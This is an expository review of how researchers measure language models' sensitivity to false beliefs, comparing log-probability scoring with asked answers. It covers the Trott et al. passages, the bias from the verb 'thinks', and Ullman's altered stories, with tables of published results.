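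The trick questions show the main weakness of forced choice. Larger models strongly preferred the tempting wrong answer. Small models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, but they preferred other, odder answers to both. A forced choice between $1.50 and $3 counts such a model as correct, although it would be more likely to write something else. The comparison with infants supports forced choice only up to a point, because looking is something an infant actually does, whereas the ratio between two very unlikely words has almost no effect on what a model writes. This was not a problem for GPT-3 on the book stories, where comparing the two locations gave nearly the same accuracy as taking the most likely word overall.

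### When asking works better

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposes the reverse pattern, that models may be better at generating things than at understanding them. Its experiments support this overall, though the results vary by task. According to Hu and Frank, models in that study generally did better at producing an answer than at choosing one from a set. They suggest this may be because the wrong options were designed to be hard to reject. If so, forced choice lowers the demands on a model only when the alternatives are fair. "Basket" is a fair alternative to "box", since both are in the story and either could hold the book.

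*BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that models got much lower results on every multiple-choice test in the paper when the options were scored by probability than when the models wrote their answers. Written answers can include intermediate steps, so the two methods differed in how much work the model could do before answering.

In *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Cho (2026) tested whether models make inferences such as "The movie is not excellent" from "The movie is good", using 6,000 items built from 60 pairs of words. Here too, questions usually produced higher scores than direct measurement, by a wide margin in the Qwen2 models, but the results are hard to interpret. The direct method compared "The movie is not excellent" with "The movie is excellent", and the right answer always had the extra word "not", which lowers its probability. In the version of the question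 with two numbered options, the right answer was always number 1, so a model that preferred "1" would get a high score. Hu and Levy avoided this second problem by averaging over both orders.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) provides more convincing evidence from tests of 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, on pairs of sentences. Below 70 billion parameters, direct measurement was more accurate at picking the grammatical sentence. From 70 billion upwards, asking the model was more accurate. This extends Hu and Frank's pattern, with the advantage of direct measurement shrinking as models get larger and eventually reversing. Researchers have good reason to use probabilities to find the earliest or smallest model with some ability, but much weaker reason to use them to measure a large model's accuracy.

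Instruction tuning changes the comparison too. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 billion parameters each: Mistral, Falcon and MPT. In the hardest set of sentences, a model had to favour "The nanny tutored the boy" over "The boy tutored the nanny". People's ratings favoured the plausible sentence in 95% of these pairs. These are Mistral's results, in percent correct:

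| Method | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability of each sentence | 82 | 73 |
| "Which sentence is more plausible?" | 63 | 84 |
| Definition of plausibility, then yes or no | 50 | 50 |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 46 | 61 |
| Short yes-or-no question | 14 | 46 |

(Guessing would give 25% on the last row and 50% on the others.)

The best question beat log probability by 11 points in the instruction-tuned model, but the same model scored at chance when the question began with a definition of plausibility. Falcon and MPT scored at chance with every question, even though their log probabilities were right on 71% to 79% of the same pairs. Instruction tuning had little overall effect on the log probabilities. Across three models and three sets of sentences, it caused two significant drops and one significant rise. Probabilities are therefore usable in instruction-tuned models, but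 they no longer give a reliable upper estimate of what the model can do.

A second experiment by Kauf and colleagues is closer to Sean's story, because the right expectation depends on earlier text. "The girl had a little beak" makes sense after a sentence about her dressing up as a canary, but not after one that only describes her as cute. In 90% to 99% of items, the models gave the key word, here "beak", a higher probability after the sentence that made it plausible. When the whole sentence was scored, including a later mention of a yellow tail, this fell to 76% to 84%. Once "beak" had appeared, the models adjusted their predictions for the words that followed, which reduced the difference between the two contexts. This is a reason to score only the location in Sean's story, not the words after it.

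### Can a model report its own probabilities?

If a model could report its probabilities accurately, a researcher could ask it how likely "box" is. Song and colleagues tested a weaker requirement, that a model's answers to questions match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. For each pair of sentences, they computed the difference between the sentences' log probabilities and the difference between the log probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" to a question about the pair. They then correlated these two differences across pairs, both within one model and between models.

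The comparison needs similar models, since any model resembles itself more than it resembles another, and unrelated models may disagree simply because they learned from different text. Song and colleagues therefore included versions of OLMo whose training started from different random values. If a model had special access to its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of such a similar model.

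Song and colleagues found no such advantage. Even within one model, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The two methods' choices agreed only weakly, with a kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Word prediction gave the same result, including for nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where models can't agree just because both are right. They acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better.

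Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) report more positive results in *Me, Myself, and π*. They asked models to predict features of their own output, such as the fifth word of a reply, without writing the reply first. Models generally predicted their own output better than other models did (p = 0.021). But the other models were not nearly identical to the ones they predicted, so the advantage could come from each model being more similar to itself than the others were to it.

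A model can give a correct report without drawing on anything internal. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined a test in which models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' internal activity. Simple classifiers that received only the input text did as well as the models. Similarly, a model asked how likely "box" is could answer correctly by working out from the story what anyone would expect Sean to think.

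A model's reports also depend on its habits of expression. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) counted how often 14 models reported having an answer on the tip of the tongue. The counts ranged from 4 for Gemma-3-27B to 1,468 for Mistral-7B. The number of answers that a model recognised but failed to produce varied much less, from 132 to 521. A researcher who relied on the reports would have greatly overestimated how much the models' behaviour differed.

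### Access to commercial models

Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can read every probability, but the provider of a commercial model decides which ones users can see. Hu and Levy note that OpenAI stopped giving the log probabilities of arbitrary tokens for one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted their paper.

OpenAI still documents an option to return log probabilities with the model's messages, but support differs between models. One user of its developer forum, in the post *GPT-5.1/5.2*, switched reasoning off to get them, because the option does not cover reasoning output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists reasoning settings from "low" to "max", with no way to turn reasoning off. CometAPI's *GPT-6 Astra の概要*, a vendor's overview, reports that OpenAI tells developers to remove the request for the likeliest tokens when they move to Astra, because the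 model doesn't support it. For Google and Anthropic, *DECK* (2026), a study of false statements by language models, records which models returned log probabilities:

| Model | Log probabilities available? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | No | CometAPI, reporting OpenAI's advice |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes, for the 20 likeliest tokens | User test in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* |
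| GPT-4o | Yes | *DECK* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | *DECK* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | *DECK* |

Google and Anthropic have released newer models since, and OpenAI's record shows that access can change from one version to the next.

Even a "yes" in the table may not be enough for Sean's story. If "box" is among the 20 most likely tokens and "basket" isn't, the researcher knows only that "basket" is less likely than the twentieth token, and can't compute the log-odds. For "laundry basket", the probability of the second token is available only if the model writes "laundry" first. A chat model also receives the story as a user's message and starts a reply, so the researcher is no longer measuring how the model continues an unfinished sentence.

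When some models' probabilities are unavailable, researchers often use different methods for different models. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics test, scores open models by the probability of each option and closed models by the text they write. A difference in scores between the two groups could then come from the method. Repeated sampling can replace the missing probabilities when both locations appear fairly often in the replies, but not when one hardly ever appears.

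Asking the model instead of measuring its probabilities may make little difference to accuracy, since the largest models tend to do at least as well when asked, but it matters more for sensitivity. If a model answers "box" in every false-belief story and "basket" in every true-belief one, its answers can't show which details of the story affect it most, but its log-odds could.

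## What have false-belief tests scored by probability found?

GPT-3 gave the right location the higher probability in 74.5% of the 192 passages, while people who completed the same passages named it 82.7% of the time. Trott and colleagues published these figures in *Cognitive Science* in 2023, and most later work starts from them.

The 16 versions of each scenario cover every combination of knowledge state, final sentence and order of mention. A program that always named the first location in the text, or that chose a location from the final verb alone, would therefore get exactly half of the 192 passages right. This balancing was needed because GPT-3's odds in favour of the Start location were about 3.7 times higher when the text mentioned that location first (a difference of 1.32 in log-odds). Which location the text mentioned last had no significant effect.

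Balancing can't remove every shortcut. In the examples that Trott and colleagues print, the true-belief version has the word "watches" and the false-belief version doesn't, so a program that checked only for that word could get both right. It helps that the researchers wrote new passages for the study so that GPT-3 could not have seen them in training. They also registered their analysis in advance.

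To test whether GPT-3 was sensitive to Sean's knowledge state, the researchers fitted two statistical models to its log-odds, one with that variable and one without it. Including it clearly improved the fit (χ²(1) = 18.6, p < .001), and the log-odds shifted in the expected direction. When GPT-3 could pick any word in its vocabulary, accuracy was 73.4%, a difference of two passages.

The GPT-3 in these figures is text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. The original base model, davinci, got 60.4% when it picked its own word, and the smallest versions did no better than chance. The study is about what a program can learn from text alone, and the base model is a purer test of that because it didn't have the instruction training.

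### Which people count

Trott and colleagues recruited 1,156 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read one passage without its last sentence, then went to a new page and typed a single word to complete that sentence. Two more questions asked where the object really was at the start and at the end of the story. The researchers excluded 513 people who got at least one of these questions wrong, 13 who were not native English speakers, and 17 whose word was neither location, which left 613 people.

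The comparison with GPT-3 depends on these exclusions. Accuracy across all participants was only 55.8%. Among participants who named one of the two locations, including those who failed the attention questions, it was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's.

Going by the published figures, the 613 people who stayed in gave about 507 right answers and the full sample gave about 645, so the 543 excluded people gave about 138. Around 270 of the excluded people had named one of the two locations, and those who did were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Trott and colleagues also report that three quarters of the wrong answers to the attention questions named neither location, which suggests that many of these people (or bots) hadn't read the story. So 82.7% is probably the better estimate for adults who are paying attention, and the researchers had fixed the exclusion rules before they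 saw the data.

The comparison was still not quite fair. GPT-3 answered both attention questions correctly on 86% of items, but its 74.5% score also includes the passages where it got the basic facts wrong. Dropping those passages would make the comparison stricter and might narrow the gap. However, GPT-3 had the whole text available when it made its prediction, while people had to remember the passage after turning the page.

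### Sensitive to beliefs and still wrong

Sensitivity and accuracy can come apart completely. Here are invented log-odds for four models on the two versions of Sean's story (positive numbers favour the box):

| Model | Sean is away during the move | Sean watches the move | Shift | Versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | −2.0 | 4.0 | both |
| B | 3.1 | 0.6 | 2.5 | false belief only |
| C | −0.4 | −2.9 | 2.5 | true belief only |
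| D | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | both |

Models B and C are equally sensitive to what Sean saw, which shifts the log-odds by 2.5 in both. But Model B favors the box and Model C favors the basket, and the shift is too small to change which location is more probable. Each model therefore gets half of the passages right, the same as chance. Model D gets every passage right, but its shift is so small that changing a word or two of the story might reverse it. Whether a statistical test would detect that shift depends on how consistent it is across the 12 scenarios.

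Because half of the 192 passages are false-belief and half are true-belief, there is a simple relation between accuracy and the model's choices. Let F be the percentage of false-belief passages in which the model prefers the Start location, and T the percentage of true-belief passages in which it does. It is right in F% of the first group and in (100 − T)% of the second, so

accuracy = 50 + (F − T) / 2

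An accuracy of 74.5% means that GPT-3 gave the Start location the higher probability about 49 percentage points more often when the character had missed the move than when the character knew about it. For the 613 people, the difference was about 65 points. Accuracy well above 50% therefore implies some sensitivity to whether the character knew about the move.

### What GPT-3 leaves unexplained in people

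Trott and colleagues had another reason for testing a language model. Psychologists disagree about whether the ability to reason about beliefs is largely innate or comes from experience, including experience of language. Hearing verbs such as "know" and "believe", and sentences such as "Mary thought that Fred went to the movies", may teach children that people's beliefs differ. In a summary for the Cognitive Science Society's blog, the researchers call language models ideal guinea pigs for this question because they learn only from language.

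GPT-3 served as a distributional baseline, an estimate of how much of people's behaviour the statistics of text can predict. Suppose GPT-3's log-odds are the same for two passages, one in which the character saw the move and one in which they missed it. If people's answers reflected only the statistics GPT-3 has picked up, people should choose the Start location equally often in both. If they choose it more often in the false-belief passage, what the character knows affects people's answers in a way that GPT-3's log-odds don't capture.

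In practice the test is a regression over all the human answers. In simplified form:

log-odds that a person answers "Start" = a + b·L + c·K + terms for the wording and the order of mention

L is GPT-3's log-odds for the passage, and K is 1 if the character missed the move and 0 otherwise. The researchers fit the equation with and without the term c·K and compared the two. Including the term greatly improved the fit (χ²(1) = 30.4, p < .001), so knowledge state still predicted what people would write even after accounting for L. Accounting for L had reduced the effect very little, since the same test without L gave a χ² of 31.7 in a later paper.

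Trott and colleagues conclude that language statistics, at least those that GPT-3 learned, produce some sensitivity to false beliefs but don't fully explain people's sensitivity. The qualification about GPT-3 matters because a positive result in this test shows that one model's log-odds fail to capture something in people's answers, and a better model trained on the same text might capture it. Since people get 82.7% right, almost any model that makes more mistakes than they do will leave something for K to explain, so the test adds little to the finding that GPT-3 was less sensitive than people.

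The inference also has a statistical problem. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, examined studies that claim one factor matters "over and above" another. If researchers measure the second factor imperfectly, controlling for it removes only part of its influence, so the first factor can seem to matter when it doesn't. In their simulations, the rate of such false findings approached 100% in some cases and was highest with large samples and moderately reliable measures.

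In Sean's case, people might have relied only on patterns they had learned from language, while GPT-3's log-odds tracked those patterns with some distortion, such as a preference for the word "box". K has no such distortion, because the experimenters set it. K would then still improve the prediction, and the test would lead to the wrong conclusion that people had used something besides language. Running GPT-3 again wouldn't expose the distortion, since it would give the same log-odds each time.

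Even if a test validly showed that text alone is not enough for a learner to reach human-like answers, it would not show that what is missing is innate. It could be social life, or having a body and moving among objects that other people can and can't see. If a model did reach human-like answers from text alone, that would show that such learning is possible, but not that children learn this way, because two learners can arrive at the same behaviour in different ways.

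The positive half of the finding, that a program trained on text became sensitive to what a character knows, seems more secure in that it needs only one example. But that program was trained on more than 200 billion words, roughly 2,000 times as many as a ten-year-old child has encountered, and its best result came after extra training on instructions. Trott and colleagues point out that a larger learner may need less text, and that the adult human cortex has about 850 times as many synapses as GPT-3 has parameters. No one knows how much text a learner of that size would need.

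### Five more tests from 2024

People who do well on one test of theory of mind don't reliably do well on others. Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024), in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, therefore put together a battery called EPITOME. It has six tasks, one of them the false-belief passages, and human results for each. Its main subject is again text-davinci-002, so the scores are now of historical interest. They are in percent correct:

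| Task | Scoring of GPT-3 | GPT-3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | probability | 74 | 83 |
| Recursive mindreading | probability | 73 | 84 |
| Indirect requests | probability | 50 | 63 |
| "Some" and "all", first experiment | probability | 25 | 59 |
| "Some" and "all", second experiment | probability | 45 | 73 |
| Short story | written answers | 62 | 46 |
| Strange stories | written answers | 83 | 86 |

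In the recursive mindreading task, the reader has to follow chains such as "Anne knows that Bob believes that Charlie saw", up to seven levels deep, and then pick the continuation that fits the story. Jones and colleagues used the PMI rule to correct the continuations' probabilities for differences in length. GPT-3 did no better than chance beyond the fifth level, while people stayed above chance through the seventh. GPT-3 showed no such drop on control questions, which had equally deep chains about things like family relations, so depth alone does not explain its failure.

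The results on indirect requests show why accuracy should be reported with a measure of sensitivity to what the speaker knows. In one example, someone remarks that it's cold in a room where the heater is broken. If the speaker doesn't know about the heater, the remark may be a request to turn it on. If the speaker does know, it is probably just a complaint. When asked whether the speaker was making a request, GPT-3 always gave "Yes" a higher probability than "No", so it was right half the time. People were right 63% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant, so accuracy alone did not distinguish GPT-3 from people on this task. However, people's answers changed with what the speaker knew, while GPT-3's log-odds showed no significant change.

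The task with "some" and "all" is similar. David has ordered three pizzas that almost always have cheese in the crust, and he says that some of them do. This suggests "not all" if he has looked at all three, but suggests nothing about the third if he has looked at only two. People divided an imaginary $100 among the possible numbers of pizzas with cheese in the crust, and the researchers compared their bets with GPT-3's probabilities for 0, 1, 2 and 3. In the first experiment, GPT-3 wrongly gave three pizzas a higher probability than two when David had seen them all, and a lower one when he hadn't. People weren't very good at this version either, perhaps because "some" could refer to the pizzas David had looked at or to all three. Both people and GPT-3 did better in the second experiment, in which David also gave exact numbers.

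GPT-3 did best, relative to people, on the two tasks with written answers. In one, it explained the feelings of a couple who break up in a story by Ernest Hemingway, and in the other, it explained why characters say things that aren't literally true. The tasks differ in content as well as scoring, so this doesn't show that written answers bring out more ability than probabilities do.

Jones and colleagues ran the distributional-baseline test on the four tasks in which they could vary what a character knew or believed. In all four, GPT-3's predictions did not fully explain people's sensitivity to what the character knew or believed. The objections to the test apply to each task, and on the indirect requests GPT-3 was barely sensitive itself, so its predictions could explain little of people's sensitivity.

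### Forty-one open models

A result from one commercial model may not hold for others, and nobody outside OpenAI could check what text-davinci-002 was trained on. Trott and colleagues therefore used 41 models with publicly downloadable weights in their replication, which appeared in July 2026, and again compared the results with the human answers.

Fourteen of the 41 models (34%) were sensitive to the character's knowledge state. Mean accuracy was 56.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. By the formula above, the average model's rate of preferring the Start location differed by about 13 percentage points between knowledge states. The best model got 143 passages right (74.5%), the same number as GPT-3. The other 27 models may also be sensitive, since a test based on 12 scenarios can miss small shifts. Models from the same family tended to give similar log-odds, so the sample is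 less varied than 41 unrelated models would be.

Accuracy rose by an average of about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters. An additional analysis tested seven larger models, including versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. All seven were sensitive to knowledge state, with accuracy ranging from 57.8% to 73.4%, but none beat the best model in the main sample, so a larger model is not always more accurate.

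Instruction-tuned models might do worse at completing sentences because their training has prepared them for questions. The researchers therefore gave the 21 instruction-tuned models the same stories as questions, and compared the probabilities of the two locations at the end of the answer. Their mean accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, but the best models didn't improve. Based on these figures, the mean for the 20 base models works out to about 53%, close to chance.

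None of the 41 models fully accounted for the effect of a character's knowledge state on people's answers. People's choices also changed more between the two versions of a story than the models' did. The best model's log-odds explained about a quarter of the variation in people's log-odds (R² = 0.26). The human log-odds are rough estimates, because only about three people read each passage (613 answers to 192 passages), so even a perfect model of human readers would fall well short of an R² of 1.

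However, some models' log-odds improved predictions of people's answers even when the regression already included knowledge state, and larger models tended to improve them more. So the models seem to respond as people do to some aspects of the passages other than who saw what. For example, the word "thinks" made both GPT-3 and people more likely to choose the Start location.

### Size, text and what improves

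The number of parameters is only part of the explanation. GPT-3's base model has 175 billion parameters, but some much smaller open models get more of the passages right. Rivière and colleagues compared two families of models at many points during training to separate the effect of size from that of the amount of training text. The Pythia models, with up to 12 billion parameters, were trained on about 300 billion tokens and stayed at chance whatever their size. The OLMo 2 models were trained on 4 to 5 trillion tokens. The one with 1 billion parameters did not improve, while those with 7 and 13 billion improved late in training. The two families also differ in other ways, such as the choice of text, but the pattern suggests that a model needs both enough parameters and enough training text to improve.

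Models also learn to reason about Sean much later in training than they learn grammar. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that OLMo 2 7B passed 80% on a broad grammar test within 25 billion tokens, but needed at least 300 billion to score consistently above chance on the passages. They searched the OLMo training data for the passages and found none, so these models had not simply memorised the answers.

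Their results for OLMo 2 at the end of its main training are a real case of the difference between sensitivity and accuracy. The table averages their figures over the two wordings of the last sentence, and its last two columns follow from the first two:

| OLMo 2 base model | False-belief passages right | True-belief passages right | All passages right | Shift in choices (F − T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
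| 1 billion parameters | 27% | 76% | 52% | 3 points |
| 7 billion | 30% | 84% | 57% | 15 points |
| 13 billion | 74% | 54% | 64% | 28 points |
| 32 billion | 91% | 55% | 73% | 46 points |

As the models get larger, their sensitivity grows steadily and their overall preference moves from the End location towards the Start location. Looking only at false-belief passages would therefore suggest that the ability appears between 7 and 13 billion parameters and is nearly perfect at 32 billion, while looking only at true-belief passages would suggest that larger models get worse. The largest model gets nearly half of the true-belief passages wrong, even though it could get them right by naming the object's real location. Much of this depends on the wording of the passage's last sentence.

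Rivière and colleagues found a reason to use the word "sensitivity" carefully when they changed the last sentence to be about the character who moved the object. In Sean's story that is Anna, who knows where the book is whether or not Sean was watching. OLMo 2 13B still gave the box more probability as Anna's choice when Sean had missed the move. Its log-odds depended on whether someone in the story was mistaken, but did not reliably reflect who.

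The same model was good at identifying the object's first and last locations, and learned to do this before it improved at identifying beliefs, as one would expect if tracking the facts is a first step. But it couldn't reliably identify who had put the object in its first location, and throughout training it favoured the character in Anna's role over the one in Sean's. A model would seem to need to track who did what to work out that Sean still thinks the object is in the box, so some of its correct answers probably come from a cruder method.

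None of the 41 models is a frontier model. Trott and colleagues left out the leading closed models because so little is known about their training, and they think it plausible that such models would do better. The 17 models that Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested are also open and have at most 70 billion parameters. The 74.5% is therefore the best result among fairly small open models that had to predict the next word immediately. It is not an upper limit for current AI, whose strongest models can reason at length before they answer.

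## How much does the result depend on wording?

Half of the 192 passages end with "Sean thinks the book is in the" and the other half with "Sean goes to get the book from the". The right location depends only on whether Sean saw the book being moved, but the ending also had a large effect on GPT-3's predictions. Trott and colleagues found that its log-odds in favour of the Start location, where the book was first, were 2.93 higher with "thinks" than with "goes to get", which multiplies the odds by about 19. That effect is more than twice as large, in log-odds, as the effect of mentioning the Start location first. GPT-3 leaned towards the Start location after "thinks" and towards the book's current location after "goes to get". What Sean had seen still shifted the log-odds under both endings, and the shift was larger after "goes to get".

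The original study did not explain this effect. In their 41-model study, Trott and colleagues reanalyzed the human answers and found the same bias in people. "Thinks" raised people's log-odds of naming the Start location by 1.02, multiplying the odds by about 2.8. To make the models' figures comparable, the researchers counted only which location was more likely. The models' effects ranged from −1.5 (the opposite bias) to 11.67, with a mean of 1.6 and a median of 1.08. They tended to be stronger in larger models. The median is the better summary because the 11.67 probably means that one model chose almost entirely by the ending.

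People responded more strongly than any model to what the character saw, but their response to "thinks" was average, at about the 49th percentile of the models' effects. Trott and colleagues conclude that language statistics could in principle account for people's response to "thinks" but not for their response to what the character saw. The models' effects varied so widely that almost any moderate human effect would have fallen within their range, so the closeness of the medians is better evidence than the overlap.

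### Why "thinks" hints at a mistake

In linguistics, a presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. "Jane returned to New York" presupposes that Jane had been there before, and "Sean knows the book is in the basket" presupposes that the book is in the basket. *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023) lists "think" and "believe" among the non-factive verbs, which leave open whether what follows is true.

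The verb "thinks" can hint that a belief is false, because the speaker could have said "knows" instead. Kouwenhoven and colleagues give the example "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store". A speaker who knew that Bo had gone would normally say "Alex knows", so "thinks" suggests that the speaker either doesn't know whether Bo went or knows that Bo didn't. A listener can therefore take it as a weak sign that Bo didn't go. Linguists call this inference an anti-presupposition.

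The narrator of Sean's story knows that the book is in the basket. If Sean believes it is in the box, "thinks" is the natural verb, because "knows" would be wrong. If he believes it is in the basket, "thinks" is slightly odd, because the narrator could say "knows". "Thinks" is therefore some evidence for "box", even in the version where Sean watches the move.

Speakers would not need to hint that a belief is false if they had a verb that presupposed it, but such verbs are rare. In *A Puzzle About Anti-Factives*, Sander (2025) discusses a claim that the Indo-European languages have none, and offers an older use of the German verb "wähnen" as a counterexample. This rarity may be why English speakers so often use "think" for beliefs they consider mistaken. A model trained on their text could then learn to expect a mistake after "thinks". Both research teams infer this pattern from how the verb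 works. Counting the true and false beliefs that follow "thinks" in OLMo's public training data would test it.

The other ending may also hint at an answer. "Sean goes to get the book from the basket" suggests that the book is there for him to get, which favours its real location. Comparing the two endings can't show how much of the difference comes from "thinks" and how much from "goes to get".

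### The same push helps one story and hurts the other

Across their 17 models, Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that "thinks" improved answers about false beliefs and worsened answers about true ones, while "goes to get" did the reverse. This is the pattern to expect if "thinks" pushes a model towards the Start location. The effect, which they call a crossover, was large and reliable (2.07 in the log-odds of a correct answer, with a 95% credible interval from 1.70 to 2.46).

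Their results for the OLMo 2 base models at the end of main training show how much the averages over the two endings had hidden. Each figure is the percentage correct out of 48 passages:

| Parameters | False belief, "goes to get" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25 | 29 | 77 | 75 |
| 7 billion | 4 | 56 | 100 | 69 |
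| 13 billion | 54 | 94 | 90 | 19 |
| 32 billion | 83 | 98 | 75 | 35 |

(One sentence in the paper describes "thinks" as harmful on false-belief passages, but the table shows the opposite.)

When the passages ended with "thinks", the largest model got 47 of the 48 false-belief passages right but only 17 of the 48 true-belief passages. A researcher who tested only false beliefs, using this most natural wording, would have reported 98% accuracy, well above the 83% that people achieve. In the 31 true-belief passages it got wrong, the model preferred the Start location even though the character had watched the object leave it. The 13-billion model showed this pattern even more clearly. It preferred the Start location in 84 of the 96 passages that end with "thinks", so a program that always named the Start location after that word would have behaved much the same.

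The ending can reverse the ranking of two models. When scores are averaged over true and false beliefs, the 7-billion-parameter model does better than the 13-billion-parameter one with "thinks" (63% to 56%) but worse with "goes to get" (52% to 72%). Kouwenhoven and colleagues describe "goes to get" as the harder ending overall, but in this table the two largest models do better with it.

Their paper also contrasts its finding that the drop in accuracy with "goes to get" did not depend on model size with Trott and colleagues' finding that the cue effect grows with size. The two findings may not conflict, because the first is about correct answers and the second is about how often models choose the Start location. A model that chooses the Start location more often can have the same overall accuracy, since it gets more false-belief passages right but more true-belief passages wrong.

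### When the crossover appears in training

The crossover appears before a model is trained to follow instructions. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tracked OLMo 2 through its main training with a strict score, which counted a model as correct only if it chose the right location with both endings. The gap between scores for true and false beliefs grew as training went on, but small and large models differed in which score was higher. A shorter second phase of training, on more specialised text, made no clear difference.

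The crossover was strongest in base models. Instruction tuning weakened it by improving results on false-belief passages that end with "goes to get" (0.37 in log-odds, interval 0.02 to 0.72). Reasoning models were more accurate than base models overall, but worse on those passages (−1.09, interval −1.93 to −0.24) and on true beliefs (−0.93, interval −1.73 to −0.11). The results for reasoning models are tentative because the intervals are wide and only two of the six model families, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, included reasoning versions. The test also took the probabilities of the two locations directly, without letting these models write out their reasoning first.

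In OLMo 2, instruction tuning mainly helped the smaller models with false beliefs and made the 32-billion-parameter model worse at true ones. Kouwenhoven and colleagues had considered whether instruction tuning would make models better at taking other people's perspectives by rewarding cooperation with a user. If it did, true-belief results should have improved as well.

Models that write out their reasoning can be just as biased towards finding false beliefs. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reprints results from an earlier benchmark of reworded stories about moved objects. When OpenAI's o3-mini went from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest, its accuracy rose from 62.5% to 99.5% on false-belief questions but fell from 65.5% to 28.5% on true-belief questions. The bias is therefore not just a product of probability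 scoring. More reasoning did not always lower true-belief accuracy, since OpenAI's o1 improved from 37% to 49% between its low and high settings.

### Eight altered stories

Changing the story itself can change what a character should believe. The psychologist Tomer Ullman used such changes in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) to challenge Michal Kosinski's claim that language models had reached the level of nine-year-olds on false-belief tasks. Ullman took two of Kosinski's stories that GPT-3.5 had completed correctly, altered each in four ways, and checked the probabilities of the competing words.

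One of the originals is about a bag of popcorn with the word "chocolate" on its label. Sam, who can't see inside, reads the label. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99% after "She believes that the bag is full of", which is right. Here is the first altered version, retold in full:

> A bag is full of popcorn and has no chocolate in it. The plastic is transparent, so the contents are visible. The bag is labeled "chocolate", not "popcorn". Sam finds the bag, which she has never seen before, and reads the label.

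Sam can now see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" 95% and "popcorn" 0%. When the prompt instead ended with "She is delighted to have found this bag. She loves eating", "popcorn" got 58% and "chocolate" 36%. An earlier version of the paper reported that the model got this version wrong too. Ullman traced that result to an accidental second space before one of the sentences, which made "chocolate" the more likely word, at 53%.

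The other original is a story like Sean's, in which John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is at school. Ullman tried two final sentences for every alteration. The table gives the probability of the answer that Ullman counted as wrong:

| Alteration | After "believes" or "thinks" | After the other sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam can't read | 98% | 78% |
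| A friend has told Sam what is in the bag, and she believes it | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

(For the bag, the other sentence is the one about what Sam loves eating. For the cat, it is "will look for the cat in the", or "on the" where the story calls for it.)

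In all eight rows, the wrong answer is more likely after "believes" or "thinks" than without those verbs. Ullman did not set out to test verbs, and the sentences differ in other ways, but we would expect this pattern if these verbs push a model towards attributing a mistaken belief. The knowledge-cue effect may therefore explain part of what looks like a failure to follow the altered story. It cannot explain all of it, because even without those verbs the wrong answer is more likely than the right one in seven of the eight rows.

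Some of the alterations are less trivial than the paper's title suggests. If Sam can neither read the label nor see into the bag, she has no reason to think it holds popcorn either, so neither word is right. In the last row, Mark and John return together, and the story says they don't know what happened while they were away. A reader could take this as a hint that someone moved the cat again. Ullman suggests another explanation for the model's answer. Training text may contain many stories in which someone looks for an object where it no longer is, and a model that has learned this pattern may apply it to both characters.

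Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. A program that gets a hundred simple products right but can't multiply 213 by 261 has probably memorised answers. The failures are a good reason to doubt that GPT-3.5 had a general method, but they are weaker evidence about how often it fails, because Ullman chose the alterations to find failures and did not report every one he tried. The comparison with multiplication also assumes that the altered story can be solved by the same method as the original. The transparent-bag story also requires inferring that someone who sees the bag will recognise what is inside.

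### Finding the missing step

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2025) examined that inference in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. They took 14 stories about transparent containers with misleading labels and added one small piece of information at a time, each supplying a step that a model might have missed. If accuracy rose, the missing step was probably part of the problem.

This study used written answers rather than probabilities. Pi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to fill in a blank with one of two options, such as "ice cream" or "jam", and collected 20 randomly sampled answers for each story and wording. Each percentage below is based on 280 answers, and guessing would give 50%.

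| Wording of the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| She looks at it, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She reads the label, then looks at it | 37% | 40% |
| She reads, looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She reads, looks and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
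| She reads, looks and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

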